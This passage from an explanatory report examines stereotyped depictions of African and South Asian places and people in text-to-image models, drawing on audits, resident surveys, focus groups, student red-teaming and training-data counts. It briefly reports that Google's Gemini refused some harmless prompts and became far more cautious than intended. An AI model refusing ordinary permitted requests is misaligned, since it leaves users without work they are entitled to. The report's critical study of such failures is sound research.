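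The results about houses and cars are examples rather than counts. The researchers showed randomly chosen pictures from Stable Diffusion, often two per prompt, and pictures from the first page of DALL-E results. If a model drew a broken-down car half the time, two random pictures would both show one a quarter of the time. The examples therefore show that the models readily produced such pictures, but not how often.

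The researchers deliberately published examples instead of rates. They cite research suggesting that vivid examples of harm often make people more aware of a risk than rates do, and they wanted to counterbalance the attractive pictures people choose to show off these models. That is a good reason to publish the pictures, but readers can't tell from them how often "fancy" failed.

They did count results for several household objects. For each object, they generated 100 pictures without a place name and more with "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa". They then used CLIP to find which continent's average picture each picture without a place name most resembled. North America was the closest match for all the backyards, 99% of the front doors and armchairs, and 96% of the kitchens. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues' (2023) policy brief on the same work, *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image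 Generation*, describes these objects as "North American in style". That slightly overstates the result, because the comparison included no European pictures and a German kitchen might well have matched North America best. The count also measures where the model sets objects by default, while the claim that the African objects looked poor again rests on examples.

### The same prompt in three versions of Stable Diffusion

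*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, both from late 2022, and XL, from July 2023. Four plain prompts described an African man, alone or with his car, house or kitchen. Another four used "a photo of an African and his fancy house" and the same scene with a Zimbabwean, a Congolese and an Ethiopian. Each version generated 50 pictures per prompt, for a total of 600 pictures in each set of four prompts.

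| Version | African man and his house | African and his fancy house | Largest group for "a poor person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Poor | Still poor | Black, 47% |
| 2.1 | Poor | Still poor | Black, 57% |
| XL | Poor | Well-dressed man, sophisticated house | Asian, 70% |

With "fancy" in the prompt (third column), Stable Diffusion XL could draw well-dressed African men with impressive houses that had local features. It did the same for the Congolese and Zimbabwean prompts, but the Ethiopian prompt still produced stereotyped pictures. Ethiopians also looked malnourished in many of the pictures Bianchi and colleagues had generated earlier, so the association between Ethiopia and poverty may be unusually strong. A test that used only the word "African" would have missed this difference between countries.

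The comparison of the three versions on "African" and "fancy" used 150 pictures, 50 from each version. Wu and colleagues looked for signs of poverty such as malnutrition, inadequate housing and poor clothing, and described what they saw. They published random examples but no count of poor and fancy houses. Unlike the *ViSAGe* annotators, they knew which prompt and version had produced each picture, so they might have judged a borderline house from the newest model more favourably. Counting the houses would have been simple. With 50 pictures per version, the margin of error would have been at most about 14 percentage points, small enough to confirm a large improvement.

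The results for plain prompts matter more for most users. Wu and colleagues report that these prompts produced signs of poverty in the people, objects and backgrounds in all three versions of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion XL could generate a prosperous African household, but did so only when the prompt specified one.

The numbers in the last column are true counts from two automatic classifiers. People checked the cases where the classifiers disagreed, which were nearly half of the total. The Asian share for "a poor person" rose from 26% in version 1.5 to 70% in XL, a shift too large to be only noise. Almost none of the poor people looked white in any version, but an auditor who checked only whether "poor" still meant "Black" would have judged the update a success.

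Wu and colleagues attribute the better images of fancy houses to the newer model's greater capability, and the shift towards Asian faces to stereotypes in its new training pictures. XL's noise-removing network has about three times as many parameters as version 1.5's, but the developer changed the training data at the same time and kept the new data secret, so either change could have caused either result.

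Gender bias grew worse over the same updates. Version 1.5 drew people of only one sex for two of ten occupations, and XL did so for eight.

### Malik Afegbua's fashion show

The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua ran into the same problem while making a series of pictures of stylish older Africans on a catwalk. According to the NPR report on Michigan Public, he first gave Midjourney prompts such as "elegant African man on the runway" and "fashionable looking Nigerian man wearing African prints", and got back what he called "very tattered-looking, poverty-stricken people".

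An "elegant" man on a runway would normally wear expensive clothes, and "fashionable looking" and "African prints" should make rags even less likely. If Afegbua's description is typical of what he got, two or three cues suggesting wealth weren't enough to outweigh "African" or "Nigerian". He gave no count and was trying to make pictures, not to measure a model, so his account shows only that a careful user could get rags despite such cues.

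He then supplied about 40 pictures of his own, including photographs of his parents, of fashion shows and of what he considered Black elegance. Midjourney lets users add images to a request to influence the style and content of the result. He altered some of the faces and bodies in Photoshop before adding the photographs. According to CNN, he then repeatedly reworded the prompt and edited the result in Photoshop. Mirilla (2023), in *How Malik Afegbua is reimagining African storytelling with AI-generated art*, thought that other people typing similar prompts would probably not get the same pictures. Afegbua told the BBC that he used three generators.

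The finished pictures show older men and women striding down a catwalk in sumptuous fabrics. Midjourney could evidently produce such a scene, but it was hard to get one using words alone. The reference photographs helped Afegbua avoid the associations attached to "African" because they showed the clothes and bearing he wanted, so he didn't have to describe them. Since he also changed the wording and edited the results in Photoshop, the effect of the photographs alone can't be determined.

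His method also required a collection of suitable photographs, skill with Photoshop and a lot of patience. A film director has these, but a communications officer who needs one picture for a leaflet may not, and will probably use whatever the first prompt produces. Afegbua gained control over the picture only by doing much of the work that the tool is supposed to save.

Afegbua believes the effort had a lasting benefit. In an interview that BellaNaija quotes, he said anyone can now ask for a Black man in a fashion show and get something like his work, "because it's now in the system". This is doubtful, because adding reference pictures to a request steers that request but doesn't retrain the model, so the next user starts from the same defaults. His pictures could affect a later model if Midjourney trained on them, but 40 photographs, or even a few hundred finished pictures, would be a tiny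 addition to the very large collections such models learn from. Anyone could have tested the claim by running his first prompt again from a different account.

### Words the user did not type

Developers can also change the wording. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people reflect the world's population more accurately. It applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter." OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the technique worked.

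Users soon found that words were being added to their DALL-E 2 prompts. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a picture of a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". The system had apparently added "black" to the end of his prompt, and the model had treated it as the text for the sign. A similar prompt produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that OpenAI then confirmed it modified "underspecified" prompts, adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population".

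OpenAI also reported that, in its internal tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. If that is a ratio of two percentages, the earlier one can't have been higher than about 8%, because 12 times that is nearly 100%. It could have been much lower, such as 1% rising to 12%. The announcement doesn't include the percentages, and the company declined to give New Scientist access to run its own tests.

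As OpenAI described it, the technique changed race and gender, not houses, clothes, backgrounds or who helps whom. Bianchi and colleagues tested DALL-E later that year, and their results fit this description. Prompts that named an occupation produced people with a range of skin tones, which they attribute to OpenAI's measures, but the African man's house still looked worn and the family in Kenya still looked poor. DALL-E also responded to "a disabled woman leading a meeting" with a visibly disabled person listening to someone else, although it depicted "a blonde woman leading a meeting" correctly. These are again selected examples, but they show that skin colour can become more varied while the old settings and roles remain.

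Besides rewriting prompts, OpenAI had removed violent and sexual pictures from DALL-E 2's training data, found that such filtering can amplify biases, and adjusted the weight of the remaining pictures to compensate. Users can't see this adjustment either, and because OpenAI used both measures, it is harder to tell which one produced the more varied firefighters.

Later rewriters do change the setting, because they expand a short prompt into a full description of a scene. A developer could use one to replace a hut with a block of flats, but the rewriters that Urman and colleagues tested tended to add stereotypes for non-Western places. The Guardian's pictures showed white volunteers and huts, which suggests that if Google was adjusting people's race or the setting for Nano Banana Pro, the adjustment wasn't working.

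Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called OpenAI's 2022 change "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased while society stayed the same. That is a little harsh for a prompt such as "firefighter", where showing a more varied set of people improves the product. The criticism is fairer for aid scenes, because adding "Asian" or "female" to "doctor" would vary the doctor but leave the rest of the scene, such as a village of huts, unchanged.

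### Gemini's Vikings

In February 2024 Google made the opposite mistake. About three weeks after its Gemini app began generating pictures of people, users started sharing historical scenes with implausible casts. Gizmodo (2024) lists Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with apparent refusals to draw white people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reports that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". Google paused Gemini's ability to generate people.

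The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when asked for football players or someone walking a dog. He said the tuning failed to allow for cases that clearly should not show a range, and that the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan writes only of "tuning", so his account neither confirms nor rules out the common assumption that Gemini was adding words to prompts, as DALL-E 2 had done.

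The Vikings and the run-down Nigerian houses come from opposite errors. Gemini varied the appearance of German soldiers in 1943, which the prompt largely determined, while Midjourney mostly drew run-down houses in Nigeria even though the prompt left their condition open. A correction that treats every unspecified person alike will repeat Gemini's error in ordinary scenes. For example, "a firefighter in Lagos" doesn't specify a race, but if a developer assigned one in proportion to the world's population, most of the firefighters would not be Black. OpenAI did not state in its announcement how its technique handled place names.

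Even the Gemini pictures changed only some of the defaults. People could still recognise the Nazi soldiers because the pictures kept the role and the uniform. Google's correction was to vary the people shown, as OpenAI had also described doing in 2022. Neither company's explanation dealt with the wealth or condition of the places around those people.

Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned and warned that it would still make mistakes. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the model as improving image quality and how closely pictures follow their captions, which should help a user who asks for a mansion more than one who asks for a house. In its December 2025 answer to the Guardian, Google promised better safeguards in general terms. Neither company appears to have published how often its current model draws an African home as poor, with or without a word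 like "fancy" in the prompt.

### Asking for an ordinary house

Afegbua is optimistic because, as he told the BBC, "the engines keep getting better". The results from Stable Diffusion XL partly support him. Bianchi and colleagues had concluded from the earlier model's failures that it could not separate poverty from Blackness, however the prompt was worded. Stable Diffusion XL, two major updates later, could partly separate poverty from the word "African", although the Ethiopian prompt still failed. Leading models in 2026 follow prompts much more closely than Stable Diffusion XL, so a user who asks one for an African man and his mansion will very probably get a mansion.

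Bianchi and colleagues had a second argument, which still applies to better models. They wrote that "we cannot prompt-engineer our way to a more just, inclusive and equitable future", partly because a picture contains far more than its prompt specifies. A user can correct the house and still get a dirt road, torn clothes or a broken car, and has to notice each of these before correcting it. The researchers had studied such pictures closely and didn't expect ordinary users to take the same care.

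Rewording prompts also changes few of the pictures in circulation if few people do it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model draws a poor house 80% of the time for the plain prompt and 10% of the time when the user adds "fancy", and one user in ten adds the word. Then 73% of all the houses are poor. If the model never drew a poor house when the user added "fancy", this share would fall only to 72%, whereas halving the rate for the plain prompt would lower it to 37%.

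A user who adds "fancy" to the prompt isn't asking for a normal house either. A set of pictures divided between huts and mansions would still leave out the homes of most people in African countries. To get a typical home in a suburb of Accra, a user might have to describe concrete walls, a metal gate and a water tank on the roof. A user in Oslo who has never been to Accra probably couldn't write that prompt, and is also less likely than someone who knows the city to notice that the first picture was wrong.

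This makes a stronger case for changing the default than for teaching people to write better prompts, although both could be done. Changing the default is also harder for developers. Bianchi and colleagues warn in their policy brief that no general strategy exists for reducing such biases, and they ask policymakers to support research that combines technical tests with the study of social power. For its pictures of firefighters, OpenAI could base the weights on world population figures. For "an African man and his house", a developer would have to decide which countries to include, how to divide the pictures between city and countryside, and whether to follow current housing surveys or show more variety than they contain.

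## What people from the depicted places say about the pictures

*ViSAGe*'s annotators all lived in the United States, so they could judge whether an Ethiopian looked poor to them but not whether the picture looked like Ethiopia. Other researchers have asked people from the places shown about such pictures. Residents object to many of the huts and costumes that outside auditors noticed, spot mistakes that most outsiders would miss, and disagree with one another about which pictures are insulting.

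### Does this look like where you live?

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, surveyed 540 people in 27 countries about pictures from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The pictures showed ten common things, including a house, a road, a dress, a wedding and a kitchen. Half of the prompts named no country, and the other half asked for something "typical" in the participant's own country. Each participant rated 80 pictures on how well they reflected the houses, roads or weddings around them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). To catch careless answers, the researchers added trick questions, such as one about apples beside a picture of mangoes, and discarded the responses of anyone who failed them.

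| Participants' country | DALL-E 2, no country named | DALL-E 2, country named | Stable Diffusion, no country named | Stable Diffusion, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.24 | 3.56 | 3.46 | 3.51 |
| India | 3.44 | 4.00 | 3.03 | 3.48 |
| South Africa | 2.70 | 3.49 | 2.78 | 3.02 |
| Mexico | 2.74 | 4.18 | 2.45 | 3.49 |
| Japan | 1.97 | 3.97 | 1.94 | 3.13 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.34 | 3.78 | 2.44 | 3.19 |

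Naming the country in the prompt raised the average score by 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. Without a country name, only Americans and Indians gave the two models a combined average above 3. The gap between countries was especially wide for houses. Americans and Canadians gave DALL-E 2's default houses an average of 3.95, while everyone else gave them 2.09.

South Africa was the only African country with enough participants. Its average score across both models rose by about half a point, from 2.74 to 3.25, when the prompt named the country, compared with 1.1 points for all 27 countries. Only the United States and India gained less, and both scored well above South Africa when the prompt named them. The published margins on the two South African scores are wide (±0.40 and ±0.30), so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

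The scores don't show why it was so small. South Africans who do paid surveys online may already live in houses fairly similar to the American default, or naming South Africa may have replaced one unfamiliar house with another. A rating of 2 out of 5 could mean that someone found the house too poor or too grand.

Picture quality may also account for part of the improvement in other countries. On average, participants found the pictures more realistic when the prompt named a country, and they said realism had moderately influenced their ratings.

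Mexicans gave DALL-E 2's pictures of Mexico 4.18, the highest score that model received from any country's residents. The score is surprisingly high given the 99 sombreros that Rest of World counted, but those came from a different model and a prompt for a person, while the survey covered mainly places and objects. Residents may be fairly content with a model's pictures of their streets and weddings even if it caricatures their compatriots.

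*Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) directly compares annotators who live in a region with annotators who don't. The pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia that outsiders accepted as representative but locals rejected often showed rural scenes and rudimentary infrastructure. Annotators often gave stereotypes as their reasons, such as stilt houses for Southeast Asia. If none of the annotators hired to check a model live in Africa, the model could get a good score for its pictures of Ghana by drawing villages.

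Basu and colleagues gave CLIP pairs of pictures and the name of the country to test whether it could replace their participants. Its higher score matched the participants' preference 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A high CLIP score for "a typical house in South Africa" is therefore weak evidence that South Africans would recognise the house. The result doesn't refute the audits that used CLIP to compare pictures with one another.

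### What an outside annotator would miss

Discussion lets people explain what is wrong with a picture, which a rating of how familiar it looks can't do. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, all at Google, ran focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) well. They recruited through academic mailing lists, cultural institutions and their own professional contacts. They invited 52 of the 219 people who replied, excluding anyone who knew the country only as a tourist or worked for a major technology company. Seventeen of the participants were academics, and nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields.

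Each participant attended two 90-minute sessions with others from the same country. In the first, they discussed good and bad portrayals of their culture in the media, then suggested prompts, along with landmarks, artists and historical events that would make a good test. The researchers turned these suggestions into 120 prompts and reworded some to avoid errors unrelated to culture. For example, they changed "A day in Lahore" to "People spending their day in Lahore" because the original might produce daylight instead of the city. They ran each prompt on two of four generators (DALL-E, Stable Diffusion, and Google's Imagen and Parti) and kept two pictures from each. In the second session, each participant reviewed the pictures for four or five prompts.

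Participants described three kinds of failure. Some pictures did not show the requested subject at all, some replaced it with a more dominant group, and others relied on a cliché.

| Prompt | What the models drew | What participants noticed |
|---|---|---|
| "Heer Ranjha" | A man dressed like a king | This is a love story from rural Punjab. Ranjha came from a farming family, and Heer was missing |
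| "Bangladeshi Language Day" | Hindi writing | Bangladeshis write in the Bengali script |
| "Bangladesh Liberation War" | Men in turbans | They looked more like Indian soldiers |
| "A Dalit family celebrating Diwali in their house" | An upper-caste Hindu celebration | Dalit families celebrate in their own way |
| "People spending their day in Peshawar" | A dusty street with a few rickshaws | The markets, frescoes and old woodwork were missing |

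An annotator in Ohio would probably accept most of these pictures, because the king looks South Asian, the family is celebrating, and the annotator can't read the script. Hindi lettering is a particularly bad mistake for Language Day, which commemorates a campaign for the Bengali language.

People from the region did not always notice the problems either. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis complained far more than Indians that the models treated all of South Asia as India. Participants from an oppressed caste explained in detail what was wrong with the pictures of Dalits, while other participants did not. A panel of Indians with no Dalit member might well have approved the Diwali picture.

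Qadri and colleagues do not claim that the study measures the models. Participants saw only four pictures per prompt, and they had spent an earlier session discussing bad portrayals in the media, which probably made them quicker to see clichés. The earlier discussion would not affect the complaints about Hindi writing or a missing Heer, because anyone who knows the language or the story can check them.

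A much larger project later collected similar complaints, this time partly in Africa. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) asked students at four universities to look for pictures they considered harmful, a practice called red teaming. The universities were in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India, none of which is a capital. Each prompt produced 12 pictures from a mix of models that included Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and Muse, with the models' names hidden. Students submitted the harmful pictures with labels describing the harm.

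| Place | Submitted prompt-picture pairs | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 6,565 | 81 |
| Nigeria | 5,152 | 183 |
| Karnataka, India | 7,536 | at least 140 |
| Punjab, India | 6,886 | 120 |
| Total | 26,139 | at least 524 |

These numbers are counts of complaints and cannot be converted into failure rates, because the students were trying to find bad pictures. In Ghana and Nigeria, the universities also paid students per prompt. "Stereotype and bias" was the most common label overall. Students in Nigeria used "hate and harassment" more than the others did.

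A Ghanaian student entered the prompt "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery", meaning the Ewe ethnic group, and the model drew a white man operating on a sheep. Ghanaian students also complained that fufu and banku, two local staple foods, looked like vague Western dishes. A "boneshaker", a familiar kind of local truck, was drawn as a bed.

Other complaints concerned manners and beliefs, which an audit that counts huts and headdresses would miss. For "An African man waving", a model showed the man using his left hand, which people in the students' community frown on. When a prompt asked for an Indian child greeting elders respectfully, the picture showed the child shaking hands instead of touching their feet. During a workshop in Nigeria, participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because they associate cats with witchcraft.

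Some of the complaints are harder to blame on the model. Ghanaian students reported the picture for "Ga Fishermen fishing on a Tuesday in Ghana" because fishing on that day breaks a taboo, but the prompt asked for a Tuesday, and viewers usually can't tell the day of the week from a picture of a fishing boat. Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a model should do in such cases.

Residents also disagree about whether they want better pictures of their culture. One Indian focus group participant hoped image generators would draw attention to little-known folk art. Another worried that cheap imitations of kalamkari, a traditional printed textile, would harm the people who make it, and a Pakistani participant wondered whether it would be better to opt out. In the workshops for *Back to the Communities*, one participant did not want models to depict small communities that had not agreed to it.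 A participant from Myanmar complained instead that he had tried almost every AI platform and none could produce a recognisable picture of Rohingya culture.

### Two scholars and nine prompts

Varghese and Rani (2025), in *From Prompt to Prejudice*, reached some similar conclusions by interpreting the pictures themselves. They gave Midjourney and ChatGPT nine prompts about religion, contemporary social life and power in India, then analysed the results using visual social semiotics, which treats the elements of a picture as signs with social meanings.

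They say the pictures show modern India, but within an old-fashioned idea of the East, present formal institutions as having more authority than communities, and turn customs into attractive scenes for a global market. Midjourney did this through artistic styling, while ChatGPT tended to reduce a culture to a supposed essence.

Both scholars work at an Indian university, so theirs isn't an outsider's view, but it is still two researchers' interpretation rather than a community's testimony. A close reading can explain how a picture makes a place look backward, which labelling the picture "poor" can't. It also depends heavily on the reader's theory, in this case orientalism, the argument that Western scholarship and art have long portrayed the East as exotic and backward. Qadri and colleagues used the same theory to interpret their focus groups, which partly explains why the two studies agree.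 The Bangladeshi participant's impression that the soldiers looked Indian, however, didn't depend on that theory.

### When is a poor or traditional picture an insult?

Few residents in these studies denied that their country has poverty or traditional dress. One Indian participant in the focus groups objected to the dirt in the pictures, saying that the villages and homes of Adivasis, India's Indigenous peoples, are clean and beautiful even where there is poverty. Another participant noted that every man in pictures of a political protest in Pakistan wore a shalwar kameez, though Western clothes are common there. Participants did not mind veils and headscarves in pictures of Eid, but objected to seeing them on Muslim women in every scene.

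*Back to the Communities*, published in October 2025, drew on workshops and a rating exercise involving 59 people from 19 countries. For the ratings, the researchers used Google's Gemini app to generate 312 pictures, entering 13 prompts three times each for eight countries. A researcher from each country and an average of two other people from there judged the pictures. The raters saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and found about half of the stereotyped ones demeaning as well.

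Ugandans found 60% of the pictures of their country demeaning, the highest share of any group, while Nigerians, the only other African group, found just 3% demeaning. The Swiss saw a stereotype in every picture of Switzerland but found none of them demeaning. Gemini showed Ugandans in rural and poorer settings even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One rater remarked that the "house type does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025".

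The Nigerian figure is less reassuring than it looks because it comes from only three raters, two men living abroad and one woman living in Nigeria. The woman found one picture of "a person in Nigeria" demeaning and was dissatisfied with it. Neither man found it demeaning, and one gave it the highest possible satisfaction score. Replacing one of the men could have changed the result considerably.

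Agreement was often poor within the other groups too. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha averaged 0.53 across all the questions for the Pakistani raters, 0.28 for the Ugandans and −0.06 for the Nigerians. The Nigerians agreed less than chance would produce on whether a picture was stereotyped (−0.35). The Pakistani raters were all women in the same age range, so their higher agreement may reflect their similarity more than how Pakistanis in general see the pictures.

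Where people live seems to affect how they judge the pictures, but not consistently. The Nigerian living in Nigeria was more critical than the Nigerians living abroad. Among the Irish raters, those living abroad were more annoyed by how constantly Guinness appeared, because it reminded them of remarks they put up with there.

Raters agreed more about clothes. The Mexican, Nigerian, Pakistani, Kazakh and Ugandan groups all said the clothes came from their cultures but were too elaborate or patterned and unlike what people wear now. This supports what Ghosh and colleagues, working from the outside, concluded about exoticism. The Kazakh group also found Uzbek and Russian elements mixed into one outfit, which an outside auditor would probably have counted as traditional dress.

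Participants in the project's workshops generated pictures together and disagreed about the depiction of poverty. They first asked for children using technology, then for African children, and finally for African children in a Congolese village. A South African participant thought the last picture "reflects day-to-day socio-economic realities in rural Africa". A British participant objected that the African children looked regimented, whereas the children in the first picture seemed to be enjoying an informal visit to a museum. She was reminded of the pictures that aid organisations distribute.

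Both could be right. The prompt specified a village, so modest surroundings were reasonable, but it did not ask for the children to be arranged stiffly. Neither participant came from Congo, so even this discussion lacked the people who would know the scene best.

Indian students in the red-teaming project complained that pictures showed poverty the prompt had not specified. The most common kind of demeaning picture showed dirty, impoverished streets, homes and workplaces in response to prompts about everyday life. Rastogi and colleagues report that this happened even when the prompt suggested a higher social status. Their example is a boy studying physics at a high school in the Indian state of Jharkhand, though studying physics at high school is only a weak sign of wealth.

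The researchers left Nigeria out of this analysis because students there commented on only 0.3% of their submissions. Students in Kano submitted pictures for "Children receiving UNICEF charity" and "Sudanese Children in a hospital". They evidently saw something wrong with these familiar aid scenes, but too few explained their choices to show whether they objected to the suffering, the helpers or something else.

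Some of the disagreement probably comes from asking people to judge one picture at a time. A picture of a thatched house accurately shows how some Ugandans live. But if nearly all the pictures of Uganda show villages, the set misrepresents the country even though no single picture is false. One rater may judge whether such a house exists, while another may be thinking of the 38 other pictures.

The Gemini app may have made the set look more uniform than the model alone would have. The researchers noticed that similar prompts entered close together produced unusually similar pictures, even for different users. They suspect the app was reusing material from earlier requests but couldn't confirm it.

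### The people who were not asked

Basu and colleagues tried to recruit participants in 88 countries and got enough responses in 27. They received three responses from Kenya, two from Nigeria and none from Ethiopia, Senegal or Tanzania. The online platforms they used have few or no workers in many poor countries. Qadri and colleagues recruited English speakers, largely through academic networks, and acknowledge that their participants may mostly represent city-dwellers and the upper classes. The students in Ghana, Nigeria and India were younger and better educated than the people around them, and probably more familiar with Western media.

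This could bias the answers about rural poverty. Someone in a flat in Johannesburg will give a picture of a village a low score for how closely it resembles their surroundings, while a farmer might give it a 5. Suppose 60% of a country's people live in villages and rate a village scene 4, while the other 40% live in cities and rate it 2. The national average would be 3.2, but a survey that reached only city people would produce an average of 2. Recruiting ten times as many people through the same website would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 3.2.

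The same bias might explain part of the gap between local and outside annotators, if the locals mostly lived in cities. It doesn't explain the complaint about Kampala well, because rural Ugandans also know that Kampala is a city.

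## Evidence from training data about where the stereotypes come from

To find out why a model produces stereotyped pictures of a place, researchers have to look at the pictures it learned from. Researchers and critics have suggested three explanations. Training collections may contain few pictures of the places concerned, outsiders may have taken and captioned many of those pictures, or the model may exaggerate whatever is most common among them. All three could be true, but they require different fixes. Adding pictures would make up for a shortage, for example, but would do little good if the new pictures came from the same tourists and charities as the old ones.

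Outsiders can test these explanations on only a few models. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and their captions, so researchers can compare the training data with the images the model generates. Midjourney's training data are secret, so any explanation of why its Nigerian houses look run-down has to be inferred from other collections. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute has described developers' attitude to questions about their data as "trust us".

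### How few pictures show Africa

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, counted the countries named in three open collections of captioned images: Re-LAION (a cleaned-up release of LAION), DataComp1B and CC12M. They chose 20 common things, such as houses, kitchens, roads and flags, and sampled up to a million English captions for each. A language model found any place named in the caption and matched it to a country using a database of place names. A classifier then removed pictures that did not show the chosen thing. On 5,000 captions the researchers labelled by hand, the method found 93% of the countries, and about 91% of its answers were right.

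These are the shares of captions that name a place, averaged over the 20 things:

| Continent | Re-LAION, English | DataComp1B | CC12M | Re-LAION, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 33.6% | 36.9% | 18.0% |
| Europe | 30.8% | 39.2% | 28.6% | 40.9% |
| Asia | 16.7% | 17.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 1.3% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| South America | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 26.4% |

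Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, yet it appears less often in the English captions than Oceania, which has about 3% of Africa's population. In Re-LAION, Africa's share was 6.4% for flags but only 2.8% for houses and 1.7% for kitchens. The number of captions per country correlated strongly with the size of the country's economy (0.84) and only weakly with its population (0.26).

More than half of the English captions named no place. From a photograph of a kitchen in Lagos captioned "modern kitchen", a model can learn about kitchens but probably not about Nigeria. The count therefore measures how often captions name African places, and the collections may contain more African pictures than were counted.

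A shortage of pictures can't fully explain the stereotypes, because India has plenty. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, searched an earlier LAION collection for country names and found about 602,000 pictures with people in them for India and 603,000 for the United States. The search would have missed an American picture whose caption said only "Texas", so the two countries are not really equally represented. When Basu and colleagues generated pictures of cars in India with Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained only on LAION pictures with English captions, the cars tended to look old and battered, although the training pictures of Indian cars were much more varied.

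Their results for kitchens also count against the idea that few training pictures lead to uniform output. The sample contained 30,818 American kitchens and 144 Moroccan ones. On the Vendi score, where 1 means all the pictures are the same, the generated American kitchens scored 1.67 and the Moroccan ones 2.52. The model did not settle on a single cliché for the Moroccan kitchens, although it made mistakes, setting some pictures outdoors or leaving out the kitchen.

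### What the filters remove

Basu and colleagues found that South America's share was 1.6% among English captions and 26.4% among Spanish ones, so a developer who keeps only English loses most of the captions about that continent.

It is unclear whether the same is true of Africa. Its share was 3.8% in Greek, 2.3% in Spanish, 1.7% in Japanese and 1.0% in Hindi, so none of these languages would help much. But few Africans speak them, so French, Arabic, Portuguese and Swahili would be a much better test. The researchers have released their code, and someone could run it on captions in those languages.

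Less is known about the effect of quality filters. The makers of LAION-400M used CLIP to discard pictures that did not seem to match their captions, then removed duplicates and low-quality entries. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that CLIP recognises objects less well in pictures from poorer places. If CLIP fails to recognise a charcoal stove in an ordinary Ghanaian kitchen, the filter may discard the picture. It might keep a thatched hut captioned "African village", because CLIP was trained on many such pairs. This mechanism is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the African pictures before and after filtering, which neither study did.

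The three English collections were filtered differently, yet each has an African share of just under 4%. This is weak evidence that the choice of filter has little effect on that share. However, the filters may all have removed the same kinds of pictures, and collections with the same African share can still differ in content.

### Who takes and captions the pictures

In the commentary that reproduced the elephant doctor, Alenichev and his co-authors trace the generated stereotypes to aid, tourism and film images. They add that some stereotyped pictures come from Africans, so using local photographers does not guarantee different pictures. They describe "autoexoticism", in which local people deliberately act out a stereotype because visitors will pay to see it. Some pastoral communities, for example, present themselves to tourists as unspoiled.

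The best count of who takes the photographs comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) collected pictures from 2004 to 2022 for 54 African countries and four European countries with populations similar to those of African counterparts. They kept pictures with coordinates showing where they were taken and, for 2,000 pictures per country, compared that place with the home location in the photographer's profile.

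| Country | Pictures with coordinates | Foreigners' pictures for each local's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 7,303 | 2.7 |
| Switzerland | 129,518 | 0.7 |
| Central African Republic | 2,954 | 3.7 |
| Finland | 119,901 | 0.5 |
| Djibouti | 5,179 | 4.4 |
| Cyprus | 77,826 | 0.5 |

In the samples, foreigners took most of the pictures of the three African countries, while locals took most of those of the European ones. Foreigners' share was higher for every country in the full set of pictures, where even Switzerland had 1.4 pictures by foreigners for each one by a local, and Sierra Leone had 4.3. Profiles are an imperfect guide to who is local, because a Sierra Leonean who lives in London and photographs a family wedding in Freetown counts as a foreigner.

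It is harder to show that foreigners took different pictures. Paid annotators answered six yes-or-no questions about each picture, such as whether it showed people or an outdoor scene. The African and European pictures got similar answers to most of them. For example, about 64% of the African pictures and 63% of the European ones showed nature. But none of the questions concerned poverty, dress or aid, so the test could not have detected the stereotypes in the audits. Naggita and colleagues also found that, in most African countries, most of the pictures came from areas of middling wealth by national standards, not from the poorest areas. Flickr is also only one site, whereas LAION's pictures come from a crawl of the web, where charities and travel companies may contribute more.

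Girrbach and colleagues provide more direct evidence about content. They had a model describe each of some 200 million people in LAION-400M, then looked for topics that were unusually common in the descriptions of each group. Their measure compares how often a group i and a topic t occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log [P(i, t) / (P(i) × P(t))]

Their summary lists five themes for Black women, including "poverty/hunger", sports and beauty. The themes for white women include pregnancy, flowers and surfing. This fits the critics' account, but a high score does not mean that a topic is common. If 1 in 1,000 descriptions overall mentioned hunger, and 4 in 1,000 did for Black women, the score would be log 4, even though 99.6% of the descriptions of Black women would not mention it. "Black" also includes Americans and Europeans, and the model that wrote the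 descriptions may have added its own associations.

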